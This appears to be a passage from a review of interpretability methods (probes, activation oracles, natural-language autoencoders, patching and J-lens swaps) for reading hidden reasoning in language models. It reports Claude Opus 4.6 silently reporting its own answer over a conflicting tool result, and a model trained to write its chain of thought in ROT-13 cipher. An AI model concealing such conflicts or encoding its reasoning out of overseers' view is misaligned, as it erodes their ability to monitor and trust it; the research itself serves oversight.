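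A text-only baseline measures how much a reader could predict without the activations. The reader must be allowed to draw its own conclusions from the text. In *Reasoning Theater*, the reader could decline to name an answer, which made it less likely to solve the question itself. The gap between its predictions and the probe's therefore shows what the text hadn't yet stated, and a reader who knew the subject might have predicted the answer as early as the probe did. The baseline should also include difficulty. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), leaving it out made the activations seem to contribute roughly three times as much.

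Researchers can test a probe and the experimental procedure by shuffling the labels among the training examples, training the probe again and scoring it against the true labels. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. When Han and colleagues did this with a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was 42.6 percent instead of the expected 33.3 percent, because models tend to discuss options in alphabetical order. They didn't count that experiment as support for their conclusion.

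The test set also has to contain values or combinations that are absent from the probe's training set. Otherwise the probe could detect the inputs 2 and 3 in the activations and output 5 because it memorised that pairing. Kudo and colleagues kept any expression in the training set, such as 2 + 3, out of the test set. Activations from the same chain of thought resemble each other, so *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* keeps all activations from one question on the same side of the train-test split.

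Addition needs particular care, because a linear probe can do it. Suppose the activation records two numbers separately, each as a distance along its own direction. A weighted sum then gives their total s, and the probe can use

score(k) = 2ks − k²

This equals s² − (s − k)², so it is highest for the k closest to s. With inputs 2 and 3, the scores for 4, 5 and 6 are 24, 25 and 24, so the probe picks 5. The probe would also work for pairs it had never seen, even if the network never added the two numbers. This could partly explain why B can be read early.

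An invented example shows how much the baselines can change a conclusion. Researchers probe a model at the last token of 1,000 questions, half of which it goes on to answer correctly. The probe correctly predicts the outcome for 80 percent of them, and a classifier that reads only the question does so for 75 percent. The probe is 30 points above guessing, but the question text alone accounts for 25 of those points. The activations add the other 5 points, or 50 questions. Suppose only the probe is right on 120 questions and only the classifier is right on 70. If the methods were equally good, those counts would typically differ by no more than about √(120 + 70), or 14, so a difference of 50 is unlikely to be luck. With 100 questions and the same percentages, the difference would be 5 and the typical variation about 4, so luck could explain the result.

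Even a reliable 5 points could mean only that the network estimates difficulty better than the classifier does. To rule that out, the researchers could sample ten solutions to each question and compare the right ones with the wrong ones. The activations at the end of the question are the same in all ten runs, so no probe can tell the runs apart at that point. If a new probe, applied halfway through the reasoning, scores the right solution higher in 65 percent of pairs, it has detected something that arose during the reasoning. But if a reader of the half-finished text also picks the right solution in 65 percent of pairs, the probe gives no evidence that the model held information it had not yet written.

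*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports such comparisons on small models that run the same layers several times. On a logic task, the probe distinguished right from wrong attempts at the same question, but a trained reader of the text did about as well. In a repeat on a reasoning version of the model, the probe scored the right attempt higher in 57 percent of 102 pairs, and the margin of error included 50 percent.

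## Can a second model describe the hidden steps in sentences?

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activation as input and writes sentences about it. It might describe, for example, that the model had added 4 and 17, doubled the sum and was about to add 7. A probe couldn't do this because it can only find a result that researchers chose in advance, and a lens couldn't because it can only list words. The verbalizer's descriptions are hard to check, because a verbalizer that can tell what the question was can also solve it, and then describe steps that the first model never took.

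### Patching an activation into another prompt

The simplest method needs no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proposed moving an activation from one prompt into another written to elicit a description. For the spider sentence, researchers would run the model on the sentence and save one layer's activation at "webs". They would then run a model on a second prompt, such as "Tell me facts about x", replace the activation at "x" with the saved one, and let the model continue writing. If the two prompts run on different models, a learned map first converts the activation. The logit lens is a special case in which the saved activation goes straight into the last layer.

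Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the method to follow how Vicuna 13B, an open model, processes the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". They took the activation at the last word from successive layers. Given the activations from the first two layers, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes only Wales. From layer 4 it described a title held by female sovereigns, and from layer 6 it described Diana.

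The second run can also add information. If the model writes "a spider, which has eight legs", the activation may have contained only "spider", and the model may have added the fact about legs from its training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that everything in the description was in the activation.

Researchers also used patching to repair two-hop answers. One question asked for the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script. They took the activation at the end of the company's description, where the model might represent Microsoft, and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of". On 46 questions where Vicuna knew both facts separately, accuracy rose from 20 to 50 percent. This suggests that the model had often found the intermediate answer but failed to use it in the second hop. The scoring was generous, though, since a question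 counted as solved if any combination of layers gave the right answer. Asking the model to think step by step gave 36 percent, but it had only 20 tokens to do so.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to read. The oracle's prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, early in the network, they add an activation from the other model:

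h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and v is the activation to be read. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about hidden instructions that the other model had received, and some were yes/no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The researchers knew the right answer to every example, but they can't know the right answers to questions about a model's hidden reasoning.

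The oracles could nevertheless report some things that weren't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the oracle received only activations from a sentence containing a person's name. It correctly gave details such as the person's favourite food or sport about 14 percent of the time for open models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. Before training, the open models scored about 5 percent.

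Most of the oracles' answers in these tests were still wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation can represent a concept that the oracle can't put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

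Even a correct answer may reveal nothing about the model's processing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and answers from that. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared a trained verbalizer, which was given activations from Llama 3.1 8B, with an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text. They used six sets of questions from earlier tests of verbalizers, such as questions about a country's currency. Both models averaged 64 percent, so text inversion could explain the verbalizer's score.

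The researchers then gave a verbalizer facts about invented people that the model under study had never learned. When asked about activations from that model, the verbalizer still stated the invented facts in 12 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the type of fact. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each type had at most ten possible values, but none of the facts could have come from the studied model's knowledge.

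*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes using one model to turn the activation into text without seeing any question, and another to answer the question given only that text. This prevents the question from influencing the description, but the answering model can still fill gaps with its own knowledge.

### Natural-language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a verbalizer without needing correct descriptions to train it on. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. The verbalizer is rewarded more for closer matches, and the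 reconstructor is trained in the ordinary way to reduce its error.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E(h, ĥ) / E(h, h̄)

E is the average squared distance between two vectors, h is the real activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstructor would score 1, and one that always returned the average would score 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

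This score doesn't require readable English. The two copies could learn a private code, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbalizer to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalised it for moving too far from that style. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the verbalizer wasn't relying much on a code hidden in the wording. But Claude had written the summaries from the text alone, by imagining what a language model would be thinking about at that point, so the verbalizer began by learning to produce plausible guesses.

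The descriptions have led researchers to real findings. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and used that value. A separate analysis of the model's features found supporting evidence, such as a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active while Claude read the problem.

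The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text, and further training didn't make these rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. All these checks used claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, so they don't show how reliable the claims about the model's reasoning are.

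Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score doesn't show whether a description is true. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs text that identifies it. A false sentence would work as well as a true one if the verbalizer consistently produced it for the same kind of activation. For example, "The model is counting the spider's legs" could identify the right activation even if the model had recalled the answer without counting.

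### Nine hundred problems answered at once

In 2026, researchers tested whether such descriptions reveal a hidden chain of thought. They used autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The test problems were Greenblatt's collection of about 900 easy competition problems, roughly 600 from American middle-school contests and 300 from Hungarian high-school ones. Each model was given ten worked examples and five copies of the problem, and had to answer immediately. The verbalizer then described a single activation, taken from the last token before the answer, about two thirds of the way through the network. It was given neither the problem nor the answer.

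Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded every description, and the researchers took the median grade. The graders looked for seven things: the model's output, the correct answer, the problem, the method, the intermediate values, a coherent line of reasoning, and any mistake that would explain a wrong output. The grades were absent, spurious, ambiguous, lax and strict. For the output, "ambiguous" meant that the number appeared somewhere in the description, "lax" that a reader could pick it out with reasonable confidence, and "strict" that there was no competing number. The graders agreed almost perfectly on outputs, much less on coherence, and least on mistakes.

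Gemma answered only 15 percent of the problems correctly, and Llama 18 percent. A model that can't solve a problem may have no reasoning to describe, so the fairest results come from the 123 easiest problems. Each model solved 45 of those.

| What the description contained | Gemma, 45 correct | Gemma, 78 wrong | Llama, 45 correct | Llama, 78 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output, at least among other numbers | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
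| The model's output, singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that might lead to the output | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The 16 percent figure is based on only seven of 45 descriptions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 7 and 30 percent. Qwen2.5's descriptions were nearly useless.

One of the best descriptions concerned the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It contained the formula for a slope, the value 14/7 and the answer, 2, along with a stray 1.5. A more typical one came from a problem about 12 scouts and 3 leaders who each need 3 bottles of water. It included the intermediate value 15 and the answer, 45. But it also included the equation "15 × 4 = 15" and did not mention scouts or water.

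These scores may underestimate the verbalizers, because Gemma may not have chosen its answer by that layer. A linear probe at that layer predicted the first digit of Gemma's output no better than always guessing 1, but the researchers had little data to train it on. Gemma may also solve some of these problems from memory, with no steps to describe.

### Invented steps

The good descriptions could still be confabulations, meaning plausible inventions presented as fact. A verbalizer that recovers "slope" and two points from the activation can supply the formula from its own knowledge. This would also explain why the descriptions were better when the model was right, since it is easier to invent steps that lead to a correct answer than to a wrong one.

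To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write fake descriptions from the problem statements and ten examples of the style, without seeing any activations. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation from each fake. A single fake usually scored worse than the real description, but the best of ten scored equally well. Picking the best of ten can convey at most log2(10), or about 3.3, bits about the activation, so nearly everything in the best fake came from the problem and Sonnet's knowledge. The real descriptions may contain more than that, but their reconstruction scores don't show it.

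The reconstructions were also too rough to capture the details of a calculation. One problem was to find how many cans of soup a dollar will buy at 24 cents each. The researchers varied the price and compared the autoencoder's reconstructions with a fixed vector, the average direction of the activations across all versions. The fixed vector was closer to the real activations for all three models. Gemma's descriptions did change with the price, but the errors were larger than the differences between versions.

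There is clearer evidence that an activation oracle for Qwen3 8B made up its explanations. Given activations from the text of the problem, it reliably wrote convincing solutions that reached the right answer, and it did so just as often when Qwen3 itself had got the problem badly wrong. Given activations only from later tokens, it sometimes solved a different problem. For a question about dividing 128 students into teams of eight, Qwen3 answered 16, but the oracle explained how to divide 32 people into four groups, and the graders gave that explanation top marks for coherence.

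A description that matches a model's mistake could still be a guess. In one problem, Gemma had to find the smallest positive n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. It answered 561 instead of 6, and the description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number of which 561 is the smallest. But Claude Opus guessed the same mistake without seeing the description. When the researchers corrected the description and pushed Gemma's activation in the corresponding direction, Gemma gave the right answer. Across 65 problems where such a correction seemed possible, however, the matching direction fixed 11 answers and a direction taken from a random other problem fixed 10, so apparently almost any push could sometimes fix a wrong answer.

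Better reconstruction may not solve these problems. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran a similar test while training autoencoders for Qwen3 8B. On nearly 5,000 mathematics problems, they checked whether any of five descriptions mentioned a plausible method. The score rose early in training and then declined, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that later training replaces information about the method with details that are more useful for rebuilding the activation. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vaguer, but doing so briefly at the end made them considerably more accurate about the text.

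They also found evidence that descriptions can contain more than the model can report. Qwen3 8B was better at guessing an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. This held for nearly every wording of the question. The verbalizer may have inferred some of this itself, but the activations evidently contained useful information. A writer's native language is a broad theme, though, and much less specific than an intermediate value such as 21.

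### Reasoning written in code

Checking a description would be much easier if researchers knew what the model had been thinking. Fang and Marks (2025) created such a case in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so that "spider" becomes "fcvqre". The model still wrote its final answers in English.

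The model answered 50 questions, each about the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. The questions described the person without naming them, for instance as the first American woman in space. Fang and Marks applied the logit lens at every token of the encoded reasoning. In the later middle layers, most clearly at layer 58, it showed the English word the model was about to write in code. They joined these words, removed repetitions and had a small language model rewrite the result as readable English. A larger model then compared this with the true reasoning, which they obtained by reversing the cipher. The reconstructions matched the true reasoning far better than reasoning from unrelated questions did, and keeping only the lens's higher-confidence words improved them further.

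The rewriting model could also have invented steps, but here Fang and Marks could detect that. The success doesn't carry over to steps that a model never writes, because the lens only had to find the next word. A model that is about to write "fcvqre" must represent that word in some form, and they could read the words one position at a time, in the right order. When a model answers (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 immediately, it has no separate position for each step. The values 21 and 42 may overlap at a single token, or the model may use a method that doesn't produce them.

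The training probably helped too. Fang and Marks made the encoded text by converting the original model's English reasoning, then changed the network only slightly, which may have left its inner layers working in English. They warn that a model that developed its own code through reinforcement learning might not map onto English as neatly.

There is also no correct text to compare a description with when the model never wrote the steps down. A grader can only judge whether the description is plausible, and the usual method of solving a problem is always plausible. If a verbalizer reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, the description would probably get full marks for method and coherence, even though the calculation researchers traced in the network worked differently.

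## How is it tested whether a decoded result is used?

Lenses, probes and verbalizers read activations without changing them. To find out whether the model uses a decoded result, researchers have to alter an activation while the model runs and see whether the output changes. In the spider sentence, for example, they could remove "spider" from the activations, or replace it with "ant", and check whether the model still writes "8".

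### Removing, replacing and swapping

Ablation means removing an activation, or one component of it, and letting the forward pass continue. To remove a concept with the vector v, researchers can subtract the part of the activation h that lies along v:

h′ = h − ((v · h) / (v · v)) v

Ablation removes part of a model's internal activity to test whether the answer depends on it. If the answer changes, the model needed something that was removed. This reveals little about what the removed part represented, because any damage to a calculation can produce a wrong answer. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, since later layers may make up for the loss.

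Activation patching means replacing an activation with one from another run. If the model then gives the other run's answer, the inserted activation was sufficient to produce it, at least in that prompt. In Merin's experiment with cities, inserting the activation from a prompt about another country usually made the model answer with that country's capital. But a whole activation encodes much more than the country, so replacing all of it doesn't show which part mattered.

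The lens-coordinate swap, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is more specific. It exchanges two concepts within an activation and leaves the rest alone, to test whether the model uses this particular content. If researchers swap "spider" for "ant", the answer should become 6, and a change to 7 would count as a failure. The formula is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

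The two columns of V are v_s, the J-lens vector of the concept to be replaced, and v_t, the J-lens vector of its replacement. The coordinates c are the amounts of v_s and v_t in the mixture of the two closest to h, and σ swaps these amounts.

Suppose activations have only three numbers, with v_s = (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant". The activation h = (3.6, 0.8, 2) is then 3v_s + 1v_t plus a remainder of (0, 0, 2), so its coordinates along v_s and v_t are (3, 1). Swapping these coordinates gives 1v_s + 3v_t plus the same remainder, which is (2.8, 2.4, 2). The third number is still 2 because it is 0 in both v_s and v_t.

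Ablation is less precise than it looks in this example because the two vectors overlap, as the vectors of related words often do. Removing "spider" from the same activation gives (0, 0.8, 2), which unintentionally lowers the dot product with the "ant" vector from 2.8 to 0.64. The swap instead exchanges the two dot products, so "spider" falls from 3.6 to 2.8 and "ant" rises from 2.8 to 3.6.

### Interventions on the bridge

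Two studies from 2024 intervened on the bridge in two-hop questions. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-2 models of three sizes prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They applied the logit lens at the end of the song's title and measured how strongly it favoured the first token of the singer's name. Depending on model size, the score at the best layer was higher than for a prompt naming another song in 71 to 78 percent of cases, where chance is 50 percent.

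They then pushed the activation slightly in the direction that raised the score, and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to the one it made for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, it did in 61 to 65 percent of prompts, again compared with 50 percent for guessing. The evidence was much stronger for some types of question. For prompts about the president of the country with a given national anthem, both effects appeared in over 80 percent of cases.

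In the smallest model, both effects occurred together in up to 46 percent of prompts. Guessing would give 25 percent, but two unrelated effects with frequencies of 71 and 64 percent would coincide about 45 percent of the time, so the combined figure adds almost nothing to the separate ones. The test also measures only the direction in which a tiny change moves the prediction, so it can't show that the bridge's effect is strong enough to decide the answer.

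In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for where each hop happens in six open models, using questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They read the activations by moving them into a second prompt, as in Patchscopes. In LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the bridge answer (here John Lennon) became readable at "Imagine" around layer 9 on average, and the final answer (Yoko Ono) at the last token around layer 16. These averages cover only questions that the model answered correctly and for which the method found the name. The method found the bridge answer in 56 percent of the correctly answered questions.

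To see how the bridge reaches the last token, Biran and colleagues used attention knockout, which stops one position from receiving information from another in chosen layers. They blocked the path from "Imagine" to the last token in seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. The results, together with other readouts, suggested that the information usually travels in the middle layers.

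The researchers suspected that a model gets some questions wrong because it computes the bridge too late, in layers above the ones that store the second fact. They tested this with back-patching, which takes an activation from a later layer, inserts it at the same position in an earlier layer and runs the model on from there, so that the layers in between can use the result. They used questions that a model had got wrong despite having both facts stored. Back-patching gave the right answer for at least one pair of layers on 32 to 66 percent of these questions, depending on the model and the position.

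That criterion is generous, because a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and some may work by luck. If the suspicion is right, the bridge should also appear later in questions the model gets wrong than in those it gets right. It did in four of the six models, by up to three layers, but appeared slightly earlier in the other two. Still, back-patching should help if a model can use a result only in the layers above the one where it appears.

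### From Dallas to Austin

In both studies, researchers looked for a particular bridge they had chosen in advance. An attribution graph instead maps the intermediate steps a model seems to take on a given prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper to the 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, introduced the method and demonstrated it on an 18-layer model. Each node in the graph is a feature of the replacement model, the more readable approximation of the network, and each connection shows how strongly one feature affects another. Researchers remove the unimportant nodes and group related features by hand.

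To study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the original's multi-layer perceptrons. It copies the original's attention patterns and includes extra nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which skipped Texas, also contributed.

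The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

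The change to "Sacramento" is better evidence than the changes in other features, because the method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer. This guarantees some agreement with the graph below that layer, but not that the model will name the right capital. The interventions were strong, though. The researchers suppressed a feature by pushing it past zero to a negative multiple of its original value, which may be far outside its normal range.

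### Turning a spider into an ant

Gurnee and colleagues used only the J-lens vectors for their swaps, without a replacement model. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token of the sentence about the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

The swap also works when the intermediate result is in a different language from the answer. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answers with the Chinese word for "big", while the lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping the English words for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

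In another test, the intermediate result was a strategy instead of a fact. The researchers showed the model a series of choices between A and B, told it that the latest one, A, had made it either happy or sad, and required a single letter as its reply. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after the happy outcome and "switch" after the sad one. When the researchers swapped these intermediate results between the two prompts, the model's choice reversed in both.

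Selected examples could be unusual, so the researchers also ran the swap on 50 two-hop questions, with each replacement chosen at random from the same category as the true bridge. A trial succeeded only if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top prediction. This happened in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Merely disrupting the model's computation would rarely produce that specific answer, so these rates are strong evidence that the models were using the bridge. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have answered without using the bridge, or the J-lens vector may have captured too little of its representation of the bridge.

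On all three models, swaps along J-lens vectors changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors. On two-hop questions, ablating the J-lens vector for the bridge changed the model's predictions about twice as much as ablating the vector from either of the other lenses. The J-lens therefore seems better at finding directions the model uses, as well as at listing the right words.

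In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the J-lens to models that answer questions about images. They found that altering an intermediate concept could redirect the model's answer to a multi-step reasoning question. The effects were generally larger when the researchers represented a concept by several words instead of one. They tested several families of models, so the basic finding isn't limited to Claude.

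### Did the swap bring the answer with it?

A swap can succeed even if the model didn't work out the answer from the bridge. Spiders and the number eight often occur together, so the "spider" vector might point partly towards "8", and the "ant" vector partly towards "6". Swapping the vectors would then replace some of the answer directly, which could be enough to change the output.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate results, such as the animals, or the answers themselves, such as 8 and 6, at different depths in the network. If swapping the animals worked only because of a hidden trace of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Among successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate result took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network. The model was evidently using the animal before it had worked out the number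 of legs. Since the figure is a median, a hidden trace of the answer could still explain some individual trials.

The researchers also tested whether the same swap works for different questions. If the model treats the new concept as its subject, swapping "France" for "China" should change its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The swap changed all three, which a single answer hidden in the vector could not explain. The researchers then tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 swaps for each. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials, or 40 percent, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

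Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. In general, they failed where the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens vector. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for number words. Either way, swaps are a less reliable test for the values 21 and 42 than for the spider. For (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, the researchers used activation patching instead. Patching affected the calculation at depths matching those where the lens had shown 21, 42 and 49 in turn.

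### How much works through the J-space?

Many sets of directions besides the J-lens vectors might redirect the answer, so Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each bridge without using the lens. For China, they averaged the activations from varied prompts that implied China without naming it, then subtracted the average over all the bridges. The difference is a simple probe. They split this probe into a mixture of 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explained 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a remainder.

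They used each part for swaps on 90 two-hop questions and counted how often the answer changed to the one the new bridge implied.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors alone | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

Swapping the J-space part was about twice as effective as swapping the remainder, though the J-space part accounts for a small share of the variance. The remainder has most of its effect through the J-space. When the researchers swap only the remainder, later layers can compute the new concept from it and write that concept into the J-space. Holding the J-space coordinates at their original values prevents this, and successes fall from about 25 questions to 5 (last row).

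Holding the coordinates fixed blocks a route, but it also keeps the original bridge in the J-space at full strength, where it can compete with the new one. The 6 percent might therefore partly reflect this competition, not just the blocked route. Either way, the answer mostly follows what is in the J-space.

The difference was even clearer when the model only had to name something it had thought of, such as a sport. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five predictions in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5 percent.

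### The same swap without an effect

Swaps can also show that a model doesn't use a readable result in a particular task. For example, swapping "Spanish" for "French" didn't stop Claude from continuing a passage in Spanish or from detecting a French sentence inserted into the passage.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on line length. They replaced every number in the forties with the matching number in the sixties along the J-lens vectors. Claude's answer changed from 46 to 65 when they asked for the length of a line, and from F to S when they asked for the first letter of that number. But when Claude continued the text, it broke the line in the same place as before. Across eleven passages, the swap reliably changed the answers to questions about length but had no effect on the line breaks.

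These swaps show that Claude keeps track of the length outside the J-space when it breaks lines, not that it ignores the length. The researchers conclude that routine tasks can bypass the J-space, while tasks that involve reporting a result or using it in an unusual way depend on it. They can't yet predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space.

### Removing the J-space

A swap tests one concept at a time. To test the J-space more generally, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token and removed the activation's component along each of them. They did this across a band of layers, and varied which layers they included to make the ablation light, medium or heavy. They left out the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens in an ordinary run, because removing those might have stopped the model from saying its answer without showing anything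 about how the model reached it.

Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all the two-hop questions correctly without ablation, but heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to near zero. Ablation affected the model much less on ordinary text, where its predictions changed little at most positions. Where they did change, the model had often relied on something it had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. After the ablation, it still wrote fluently but continued the text more generically.

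The effect of ablation varied widely across fourteen tasks. Even heavy ablation hardly affected how well the model classified the sentiment of a text, judged whether a sentence was grammatical, answered multiple-choice questions or found an answer in a given passage. It reduced performance in translation, summarising, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets to well below that of an unablated smaller model, Haiku 4.5. This contrast makes it unlikely that ablation simply damages the whole network. But the tasks it hardly affected also tend to need only a short or preselected answer, so the difference may not be due to reasoning alone.

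Mathematics allows a more direct comparison, because the same problems can be given with different instructions. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the ablation did much less harm when Claude wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The researchers' explanation is that once Claude has written down an intermediate result, such as "21", it no longer has to keep it in the J-space.

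The design of the ablation may also contribute, because it doesn't remove words the model is about to write. When Claude works through (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 in writing, "21" is a likely next token just before it appears, so the ablation leaves it in place. If Claude has to answer at once, "21" is an unlikely next token and the ablation can remove it. The ablation is therefore milder for the written calculation at the points where Claude writes its intermediate results.

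### Moving a state out of a chain of thought

The J-space ablation tests what a model needs, while two studies from 2026 used patching to test whether a single activation from a chain of thought is enough to solve a problem. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave two open models the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K under two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and a direct prompt asking for only the final number. They saved the activations from the written reasoning, then inserted one at a time at the end of the direct prompt for the same problem, in the same layer, and let the model continue.

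| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the direct prompt | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Correct with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| At least one patch gave the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row includes nearly all the problems where the written reasoning had failed, which is the basis for the paper's title. But LLaMA's reasoning on these problems is about 180 tokens long, and the researchers took activations from about half of the model's 32 layers, so they had nearly 3,000 chances to solve each problem. As a control, they replaced activations that had worked with random vectors of the same length. The random vectors still led to the correct answer 20.7 percent of the time. The content of the activation therefore usually mattered, but a search through thousands of random vectors might also solve many of the problems.

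It is also doubtful that the successful activations contained a solution. After a patch, the model often wrote out its steps despite the instruction to give only a number. LLaMA was right 62.5 percent of the time when it wrote a full solution, but 10.8 percent of the time when it gave just an answer, which is hardly better than with the unpatched direct prompt.

Many of the patches may work by getting the model to start reasoning in writing and so solve the problem afresh, since the question is still in the prompt. This is likelier than the patches mainly transferring finished results. If they did that, activations from the numbers that the reasoning had calculated should have worked best, but in LLaMA these succeeded in 19.2 percent of attempts, compared with 41.8 percent for activations from verbs. Activations from the first quarter of the reasoning also did better than those from the last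 quarter.

In an example from Mehrafarin and colleagues, three cats each eat 60 grams of food twice a day, and the model has to say how long 720 grams will last. Its original reasoning left out the number of cats and gave 6 days. When given an activation from near the start of that reasoning, the model wrote a new solution and reached the correct answer, 2 days. This shows that the activation was enough to start a successful attempt, but not that it already contained the answer.

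A follow-up by Mehrafarin and Konstas, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles and questions about everyday knowledge. In the late layers it tested, an average of 17 percent of LLaMA's activations and 28 percent of Qwen's led to the correct answer. For each question, the researchers averaged the activations that had worked, c⁺, and those that had failed, c⁻, and calculated the direction

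d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

Before the model began its answer, they rotated the last activation of the direct prompt to point along d, without changing its length.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct prompt, rotated to the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct prompt, rotated to the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

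The rotated models wrote 19 tokens per question on average, about a tenth the length of the written reasoning. On one arithmetic problem, the model answered −40 directly and 80 after written reasoning. After the rotation, it wrote four short lines and gave the correct answer, 48.

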